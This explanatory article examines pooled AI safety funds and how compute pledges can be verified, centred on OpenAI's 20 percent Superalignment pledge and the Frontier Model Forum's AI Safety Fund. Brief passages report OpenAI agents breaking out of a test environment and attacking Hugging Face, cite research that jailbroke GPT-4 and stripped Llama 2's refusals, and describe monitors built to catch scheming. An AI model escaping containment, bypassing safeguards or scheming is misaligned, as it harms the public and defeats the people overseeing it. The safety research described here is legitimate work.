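# Pooled funds for AI safety research and the verification of compute commitments

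## What a pooled fund does and what a compute commitment promises

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Some of this work takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, and the rest in universities, non-profits and small independent groups. Since 2023, AI developers, governments and philanthropies have promised these outside researchers money and compute (computing power). Much of this support passes through a pooled fund, a single budget that several funders contribute to and spend through a common process. The fund's administrator holds the money, signs agreements with recipients and reports on them.

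A promise of compute is harder to interpret than a promise of cash. Compute is usually an in-kind contribution, meaning goods or services instead of cash, and what the giver has promised depends heavily on the wording.

### Why researchers need both

Safety research needs cash for salaries and machines for experiments. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has lent free computing time to safety researchers, says that useful safety work often involves cutting-edge models, which are so expensive and cumbersome to run that many researchers outside industry cannot do the work. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports a survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, in which the typical respondent could use four GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) for days at a time. The sample is small, and it is far from random because the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. *Who Gets to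 Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 85 percent of academic respondents had no budget for cloud computing, meaning machines rented over the internet.

The shortage is a particular problem for safety because outsiders are the people who might check developers' claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made this argument early and recommended that governments pay for compute that academics could use to verify the industry's claims. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap in compute coincided with a smaller presence of academic-only teams in compute-intensive topics, especially work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

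*Resource Democratization*, however, reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the heaviest users of compute in the survey were also the most concerned about getting enough of it. Safety funders support people with very different needs. An economist who models the incentives of AI systems needs a salary but little compute, while someone who retrains large models needs a cluster. Compute is therefore a bottleneck for some safety projects and nearly irrelevant to others, and a fund that can offer only salaries or only compute will turn away good work.

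### What the intermediary is for

Every funder that runs its own grant round needs staff to read proposals, check applicants and draw up contracts. Applicants also spend time on each round. Allen and Taufer list the budgets, data plans, team-building and university paperwork that a proposal requires, and point out that universities' overhead payments do not cover the effort that goes into unsuccessful proposals.

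A shared application process reduces work for both applicants and funders. The Alignment Project is a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that funds research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Ten bodies backed the project at its launch or soon after. If each had run its own round, researchers could have had to fill in ten forms for the same idea.

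A pooled fund also puts some distance between developers and the researchers who examine their models. If a developer directly pays the people who look for faults in its models, readers will wonder whether it chose lenient researchers, and the researchers may worry about their next grant. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and draws on money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its purpose as independent research, including standardised evaluations by third parties. When OpenAI put money into the Alignment Project in February 2026, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, gave a related reason: "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" (quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development*, 2026).

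How much distance a fund provides depends on who runs it. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the AI Safety Fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include those same four developers, has managed the fund since. The Alignment Project is also looser than a typical pooled fund. Researchers submit one application, but each funder may score it by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Funders other than the British government may also attach their own terms to the grant.

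### From pledge to result

Support begins as a public pledge, becomes a signed agreement, and then passes to the administrator, to a project, and to the researchers, who use it to produce published work. Some of it can be lost at every step, and a different record would show each loss.

The World Bank (2025), which acts as trustee for pooled funds in fields such as pandemic preparedness, defines a pledge as an "expression of intent to make a contribution". At this point the announcement is the only record, and if it is vague, later bookkeeping can't fix it. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to causes such as health research but gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted, so there is no date by which the money is due. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged $1 billion over the next year.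 Although the sum is far smaller, this is a much better promise because an outsider will be able to tell if the Foundation misses it.

A pledge becomes an obligation when the donor signs a contribution agreement. The glossary of the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* site defines this as a legally binding document that specifies the currency, amount, payment dates and terms. The sum can shrink or become conditional between the pledge and the signature. Funders also divide grants into tranches, parts that they release separately, often only when the recipient has met a condition. Two pledges of $10 million therefore differ greatly if one donor owes the money on fixed dates and the other owes most of it only after a review. Readers could see this difference in the agreements if the parties published them.

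After pledging, the donor has to pay. The Global Agriculture and Food Security Program, a pooled fund for farming, is a rare clear example of the gap between pledges and payments. By 31 March 2013, pledges and contributions to its public sector window had reached the equivalent of $982 million, of which donors had paid $783 million, leaving about a fifth unpaid (World Bank, 2013). This doesn't show that any donor broke a promise, because some instalments may not have been due yet. The Bank puts overdue instalments in a separate category, "contribution past due". The record to look for is a regular trustee's report that lists the amounts pledged, paid and past due.

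Money can also sit with the administrator or go on running costs instead of reaching projects. A dated list of awards, with recipients and amounts, would show how much had gone to projects. American non-profits' tax filings are a weak substitute. In March 2026, the latest filing from OpenAI's non-profit covered 2024, when it granted $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in the WTOP News report that such forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission.

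An award does not mean the money has been spent. The Alignment Project pays in arrears, after the recipient has reported the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* page sets out monthly payments tied to milestone reports, with advances only in exceptional circumstances. This protects the funder, who keeps the money if the work never happens, but it is harder on a small group with no reserves, which has to cover salaries until the payment arrives. The drawdown is the part of a pledged amount that recipients have used, and the evidence for it is in invoices, milestone reports and, for compute, machine logs.

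The research is the last stage. Recipients of Alignment Project grants submit a final report, and staff compare it with the outcomes in the agreement. The Center for AI Safety asks users of its cluster to thank it in a standard sentence in their papers, so any reader can trace a paper back to the cluster. This method misses projects that used the cluster but produced no paper.

### The forms of a compute commitment

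A developer can promise a share of its own computing power to safety research, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent. Such a promise needs a baseline because developers keep buying chips, and a fifth of what a company has on the day of the promise may be a small fraction of what it has three years later. It also needs a rule for what counts as safety compute, the computing power that a company reports as used for safety research.

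*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a way to account for a company's compute, although its aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, not a gift to researchers. The company would log every workload in GPU-hours, convert its various chips into one unit (such as the equivalent of an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip), sort the workloads by purpose, and estimate how much capacity was idle. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research and development that makes its models more capable, 4 percent for other research and development, and 4 percent for classifiers that detect misuse. Another 7 percent is idle, and the rest serves customers.

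Suppose that all of the "other" research is safety research. Without changing how it uses its chips, the company could then report that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, or 6 percent if it counts only research and development in the total. If it counts the misuse classifiers as safety and leaves out the idle machines, it gets almost 9 percent. Dean and Larsen treat work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The Center for AI Safety similarly excludes from its cluster work that improves safety only by improving general capabilities. A company with a more generous rule would report a larger number.

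Outsiders cannot see any of these logs, so a promised share of compute needs assurance more than any other form of promise. Assurance is an independent examiner's published opinion on whether the records support a stated claim. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports.

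Promises in accelerator-hours are much easier to check. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip of a stated type, available for one hour. The best collection of examples comes from outside AI safety, in the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers in all fields access to computing. The NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised NAIRR one million hours on NVIDIA H100s. Even with the chip and quantity settled, the period matters. One million hours could be about 114 chips running continuously for a year or about 1,370 for a month, and the difference is important to a team planning a large training run. The NSF also lists a contribution of 100,000 hours of GPU access without naming the chip, which makes it harder to value because chips of different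 generations differ so much in speed.

How useful a promised GPU-hour is also depends on the user's place in the queue and on the network connecting the chips. The Center for AI Safety sets no limit on GPU-hours for researchers with approved projects. But a job stops after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer one, the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and in the weeks before conference deadlines it may be impossible to reserve any. The center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* is an example of a full hardware description: 32 machines, each with eight 80-gigabyte A100s (an older NVIDIA chip) and 1,600 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The bandwidth matters because a model too large for one machine has to run across several.

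Companies more often promise compute credits. A compute credit is a balance, stated in money, that the holder can spend only on one provider's computing or model services. Microsoft offered NAIRR $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service, and the Microsoft page for researchers named some of the hardware, including A100s for select projects. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in credits and software tools to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the White House fact sheet had no delivery period, no division among agencies and no method for calculating the dollar values. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the eleven, was more specific about its own part. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis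 Mission*, it pledged up to $50 million over three years for selected research proposals, as credits on existing contracts. Because the pledge says "up to", AWS could provide a tenth of that amount and still meet it.

The value of a compute credit depends mainly on the price at which it converts into machine time, which the provider usually sets. For this reason, credits and cash can't simply be added together. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) listed £5 million in AWS credits alongside the Alignment Project's cash grants of up to £1 million per project, but researchers can use only the cash to pay colleagues.

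Finally, a developer can promise access to its models. OpenAI offered NAIRR up to $1 million in model-access credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change, according to the NSF list. Anthropic's promise doesn't specify how much the researchers can use the model, and ten researchers might send it a hundred requests or ten million. The promise's value also depends on which version of the model they get, for how long, and how much of the model they can access. Both companies usually provide access through an API, which lets a user's program send requests to a model on the company's machines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, observes that this doesn't give users access to the models themselves, which limits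 the research they can do. API credits therefore don't help a safety researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings.

### Delivered, used, additional, good

Whether a funder kept its promise can mean any of four things, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

Delivery is the simplest part of a commitment to verify, since it means checking whether the money reached the administrator and the credits reached an account. It helps to require a report on delivery by a fixed date. The European Commission's RAISE scheme, which collects in-kind pledges of models, computing and licences for science, will review pledges and progress every year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

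Determining whether anyone used the contribution requires data on drawdown, not just a headcount. Allen and Taufer report that the NAIRR pilot supported approximately 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. This is good evidence that people used the programme, but it does not show how much of each company's contribution they used.

Additionality is the extent to which a contribution adds to what people would have given or done without it. A provider might give credits to researchers who would otherwise have bought the same computing hours from it. The credits would then be delivered and spent, but would add very little research. Some records can help assess additionality. For example, the grant terms in *Schedule 1* from Isambard, a British supercomputing service, require holders to declare any other public funding they have sought or received for the same costs.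 This would reveal two public grants for one expense, but not private funding. No record shows what a donor would have done otherwise, so any claim about additionality rests on comparison with earlier budgets and plans and will stay somewhat uncertain.

Overlapping support also makes it harder to assign credit for results. At one point, the Center for AI Safety accepted new outside applications to its cluster only from researchers who already had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Both organisations can fairly list the resulting papers, and a reader who adds up the two lists will count the same papers twice.

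Judging the quality of the research requires reading it. The Center's list of supported work includes both an attack that automatically bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems and a method for detecting malware on Android phones, and each adds one to a count of papers. The amount of compute used is no better a measure of quality. Another study on the list cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

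## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Most readers took the pledge to be for one of the company's own teams. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine that it had never received the compute. This is the best-documented dispute over a compute commitment. It involved no pooled fund, and no outside researcher was due to receive any of the compute. But if a developer promised a share of its compute to a fund in the same words, the fund would have the same trouble working out what it was owed.

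### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The pledge appears twice, in slightly different forms. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". There it also called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

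The phrase "secured to date" fixes the baseline at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI bought later do not count. "Secured" could cover only the machines already running by then, or it could include capacity under contract for the following years. The second meaning would make the promise larger and give OpenAI a legitimate reason to deliver slowly. The four-year period is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might have promised 20 percent in every year or 20 percent of a single year's compute, spread over four.

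Some readers soon missed that the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date", so its readers could easily have thought the pledge would grow with the company. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The pledge was not a small share of the compute OpenAI had that week, but it could become a small share of what the company would own by 2027.

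### What people close to the team reported

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave the first detailed account of what the team had received. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

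Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

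One source told him that the company never decided how to measure the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it was due 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or a variable amount, perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

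Leike supported part of this account under his own name. After resigning, he posted that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research had become harder and harder to do. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. The people Kahn interviewed disagreed about the cause of the shortage, but none disputed that it existed.

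These people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI at that time required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, although Altman said that it had never done so. The sources knew the most about the compute budget, but they weren't neutral, because they saw the matter from one team's side and had just lost an internal fight over resources. Their account is good evidence of what this team received and much weaker evidence of what OpenAI spent on related work elsewhere.

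### What each reading would have delivered

The possible readings of the promise imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 yields 100 units a year, or 400 units over the four years. The table shows the units owed to alignment research under each reading that Kahn's source described, using 1, 1, 2 and 16 units in successive years as an example of a back-loaded plan. The last column covers the roughly ten and a half months from the announcement to the middle of May 2024, with compute used evenly within each year.

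| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5 percent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Back-loaded | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 | about 0.9 |

When OpenAI dissolved the team, the first reading would have required about twenty times as much compute as the third. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute secured as of July 2023. If they are right, OpenAI did not give the team 20 percent each year. But a team that received 5 percent a year would also have fallen far short of 20 percent, so their statement is compatible with both the second and third rows of the table.

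The back-loaded plan would have suited the research OpenAI described in 2023. The company wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. A team on that path might need few chips in the first year and a great many in the fourth. But it is doubtful that OpenAI was following such a plan, because it reportedly kept refusing the team's requests for more compute in the first year and never told the team that a larger share was coming. If OpenAI had scheduled most of the compute for 2026 and 2027, it could easily have told its researchers so when they asked for more.

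### Why a small share of the fleet proves little

OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown since 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that its fleet of chips triples every year, from 100 units to 300, 900 and 2,700. A constant 20 units a year would be 20 percent of the fleet in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. In that case, OpenAI could keep the most generous fixed-baseline version of its promise and still devote less than 1 percent of its chips to the promised research by the fourth year.

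Someone who understood the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI owned each year would have expected 20, 60, 180 and 540 units, or 800 in total. That is ten times the total under the first reading in the table and forty times the total under either of the other two. Much of the public anger about the pledge probably comes from people who expected 800 units.

The fixed baseline matters for interpreting the figure people now cite most often, that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. This figure comes from Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI and Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The summary does not specify whether it is a share of the July 2023 stock or of the larger fleet OpenAI had by the time it dissolved the team.

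If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent refers to the July 2023 stock, the team was getting 1 or 2 units a year. That is well short of 5, let alone 20, and would be excusable only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. If the figure refers to the growing fleet, the team could have received more. The fleet would have to be 2.5 to 5 times its July 2023 size for 1 to 2 percent of it to equal 5 units a year. A fleet that grew smoothly and tripled in a year would have reached about 2.6 times its original size by mid-May 2024, so at the upper end of the New Yorker's range, the team could have been receiving about 5 units a year by then. For the same share to equal 20 units, the fleet would have to reach 10 to 20 times its original size in under eleven months, which is hard to believe. The New Yorker's figure, if accurate, is therefore strong evidence against the idea that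 the team got 20 percent a year, whichever baseline it uses. It doesn't show whether OpenAI met a weaker version of the promise.

The age of the team's hardware isn't a breach in itself, because OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date", and those chips would be old before the four years were up. But older chips do reduce the team's share of computing capacity. If the team had 2 percent of OpenAI's chips by number, and each ran at a third of the speed of the others, it had only about 0.7 percent of the company's capacity. "Oldest" also suggests that the team got the worst of the stock, when a fifth of everything OpenAI had secured would presumably have included some of the best.

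The 1 to 2 percent figure next appeared in a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state cites the 2023 pledge and alleges that OpenAI gave the pledged work only 1 to 2 percent of its computing power, on older technology and the least powerful chips. The state adds that researchers suspected the company of keeping better hardware for work that made money. The Decoder also reported the 1 to 2 percent allegation. The state quotes an email that Leike sent to the board before the team disbanded, in which he ranked OpenAI's priorities as product and revenue first, then capabilities and research, "with alignment and safety coming third".

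The lawsuit probably does not independently confirm the number. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state says it relies on "information and belief" for everything except the defendants' public statements, and it cites the New Yorker article as a source on Altman's conduct. The email is more useful because Leike wrote it at the time and sent it to people who could have checked its claims. But it concerns priorities, and the part Fox Business quotes contains no figure for compute.

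### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it had taken and would take to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators restated the promise more loosely than OpenAI had made it, leaving out the fixed baseline and the four-year period and replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

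Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He kept the fixed baseline by referring to resources the company "had secured", and wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not only one team. In his passage on compute, he gave no figure for what OpenAI had used so far and no schedule for the rest. The next day Altman posted that at least a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. His post omitted the baseline and the period, and taken literally it promises far more than the announcement did.

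Critics replied that OpenAI had introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, and that everyone, including people close to the company, had understood the compute to be for that team. The opening paragraph gives this reading some support, since "this effort" directly follows the mention of the new team and its leaders. But in a later paragraph OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and said that many teams would work on it. On a fair reading of the whole announcement, compute that another team used for superintelligence alignment would count toward the pledge.

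The company's new version is still wider than that. In 2023 OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation and bias. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would include all of that work. The change matters because a company that sells chatbots has to use compute to make them safe and reliable, with or without a pledge. If such work counts, OpenAI could reach 20 percent of its 2023 compute stock with little or no additional research on superintelligence. How much it could claim would depend on the rule for what counts as safety compute, which OpenAI did not publish with the pledge.

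The company-wide reading weakens the inference from Kahn's report. If the Superalignment team received 2 units a year and other teams used 3 on the same problem, OpenAI would have met the 5 percent version of its promise while turning down every request its best-known safety team made. But nobody has published evidence that other teams did so. It would also be odd for the company's "chief basic research bet" to get less than half of that compute. OpenAI did not use this defence when Fortune asked for comment in May 2024. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's posts, but the parts Kahn quotes are about testing and security and don't mention the 20 percent.

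Together, the reports make it very likely that the Superalignment team never received 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute in any year. It is also fair to conclude that OpenAI let the public believe in a larger promise than the one it later defended. Whether it broke the literal promise is much less certain, because that depends on the schedule and on other teams' work, and outsiders don't have a record of either.

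### The records that would have settled it

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not mention the compute pledge, although it would be an obvious thing to cite because the state calls OpenAI's assurances about safety deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) do not mention it either. Both concentrate on the July attack and on how OpenAI tests its models.

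The complaint is still relevant to the question of records. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with publicly available material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. If a state with subpoena power has trouble getting internal documents about a cyberattack, five senators had little chance of getting a compute budget by sending a letter.

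The most valuable document would have been an inventory dated 5 July 2023, listing the chips OpenAI was running, by type and number, and the capacity it had under contract, with delivery dates. An outsider could have used it to determine what 100 percent was and whether "secured" included machines that had not yet arrived. A written schedule from the same month, even a single line giving the amount due each year, would have shown which figure was right, 80 units or 20. If OpenAI never wrote one, that would also be informative, because a company can hardly work toward a target it has not defined.

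The quarterly budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 would show how much compute managers allotted to the Superalignment team and to every other team working on the same problem. The logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips would show how many accelerator-hours each team actually used, by type of chip, and whether the claim about the oldest hardware is true. The flex requests, with dates, amounts and reasons for refusal, would show how much more compute the team could have used. They might also show whether managers refused requests because they needed the chips for another alignment project or for a product.

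To test the company-wide version, an examiner would also need a list of the projects OpenAI counted as safety work, made before anyone added up the compute hours. A list written after the complaints began would be much weaker evidence, because the company could choose its categories to reach the total it wanted.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that give four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, more access to its internal material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they may see versions of models saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The list does not include compute budgets or usage logs, and no outsider is known to have access to them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning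 run (training by trial and reward), and it could learn a lot about how the company monitors that run without finding out what share of OpenAI's chips went to alignment.

The records since May 2024 also matter, because the pledge's four years do not end until July 2027. If OpenAI is following the back-loaded plan in the table, it has to provide 16 of the 20 units in the final year, which began in July 2026. At the assumed growth rate, those 16 units would be about 0.6 percent of its fleet.

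## The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

On 25 October 2023, three months after OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, a smaller commitment of more than $10 million in grants for researchers outside their companies. It was the first safety fund to pool money from rival AI developers. By the end of 2025, more than two years later, the fund had awarded most of this money, at least $9.2 million, but it had also lost its outside administrator.

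### Who gave the money and who approves the grants

The companies had four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gave only a combined total for all eight contributors. Cause IQ, a site that compiles American non-profits' filings, lists a $1 million grant for the fund from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. If that was Schmidt's whole share, the other seven gave about $9 million or more, and the four developers could have provided anywhere from less than half to nearly all of it. Their share matters because a fund that depends on the companies whose models it tests has more to lose by displeasing them.

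Earlier in 2023, the developers had promised the White House that they would help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and the Forum described the new fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. It is therefore harder to judge how much new funding their contributions added, since they might have had to pay for similar work anyway.

The Schmidt grant went to Meridian Prime, an affiliate of the Meridian Institute, which was the fund's first administrator. Meridian Prime is a 501(c)(3) public charity, according to Holdings' *Meridian Prime Inc*. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, shows $2 million in membership dues, no contributions and no grants. The fund's money therefore did not pass through the Forum's accounts in that first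 year.

It is less clear who approved grants. The Forum announced that an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers would support Meridian's work, but "support" could mean anything from occasional advice to a vote on every proposal. Either way, developers' staff were meant to have some role from the beginning. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described the arrangement as a partnership with the Forum that would draw on its members' expertise.

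### Two years from pledge to second round

The table follows the fund from its announcement. Where the sources give only a month, the delay is approximate.

| Date | Event | Time since the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Developers and philanthropies announce over $10 million | |
| April 2024 | Meridian reports that it is awarding the first grants | 5 to 6 months |
| November 2024 | Meridian reports on the first recipients and opens a new call | about 13 months |
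| January 2025 | Applications close for the second round | about 15 months |
| May 2025 | Meridian announces its closure | over 18 months |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the second round | about 25 months |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the recipients | over 25 months |

The fund made its first grants without an open competition. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian said the grants would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers it had approached. This is a sensible way to start quickly, but researchers nobody at the fund had thought of could not apply. Meridian promised to name the recipients in July 2024. The update that the Forum later cited for their names dates from November, four months later.

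The open calls followed in November and December 2024, and applicants had six to nine weeks to respond. Some had less because the calls took time to reach them. UC Santa Cruz (2024) sent the November call to its researchers on 4 December, which left them under seven weeks, and the university's internal deadlines were earlier.

Applicants then waited about ten months for a decision on projects that could last at most a year, which is a long time in this field. Meridian's calls linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. When the Forum named the recipients, a model released at the application deadline was only weeks from being old enough to count among the models a frontier model must outperform. Meridian's closure probably caused part of the delay, but the notice came nearly four months after the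 first deadline, and the Forum took about six more months to make the awards.

### What the grants paid for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the first round of funding at $4 million for 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. Their projects dealt with biological safety tests, ways to address dangerous capabilities, and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second round provided more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, or about $473,000 each.

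Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity both set a range of $350,000 to $600,000 per grant. Its *RFP* (2024) for work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and synthetic media capped budgets at $500,000. The averages do not show how much each project received, and the Forum published no individual amounts for the second round.

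According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the 11 grantees were chosen from over 100 proposals. Four are universities, and the rest are companies, non-profits and research groups. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is building monitors that look for scheming (an AI agent covertly pursuing its own goals) without access to the model's internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins that mimic known biological threats, and the University of Toronto is studying how AI agents regulate one another through sanctions.

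The Forum lists synthetic content among the subjects of this round, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it, so it is unclear which project covers it. Two recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already completed projects with the fund's support, so the 23 grants went to at most 21 organisations.

### The change of administrator

Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 (the Forum gives the date as June) that it would wind down its operations. Meridian worked mainly on climate, food and public health, and it blamed its financial crisis on a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American non-profits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September. Nothing in its notice suggests a problem with the AI Safety Fund, which was a small part of its work, but the fund still had to find a new host after receiving applications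 and before making awards.

A grant agreement binds the administrator that signed it, so after such a transfer that administrator has to finish the grant or arrange for a successor to take over its duties. Meridian said it would wrap up its existing contracts and transfer some initiatives where possible. Applicants in the second round had confirmed that they could sign Meridian's template agreement, but the Forum has not said in its announcement whether the recipients signed the same text. The transfer also affects the contributors' agreements, because an American charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, and any money that moved from Meridian Prime to a trade association would need terms restricting its use. Without those terms, a reader cannot tell whether the contributors can now redirect what is left.

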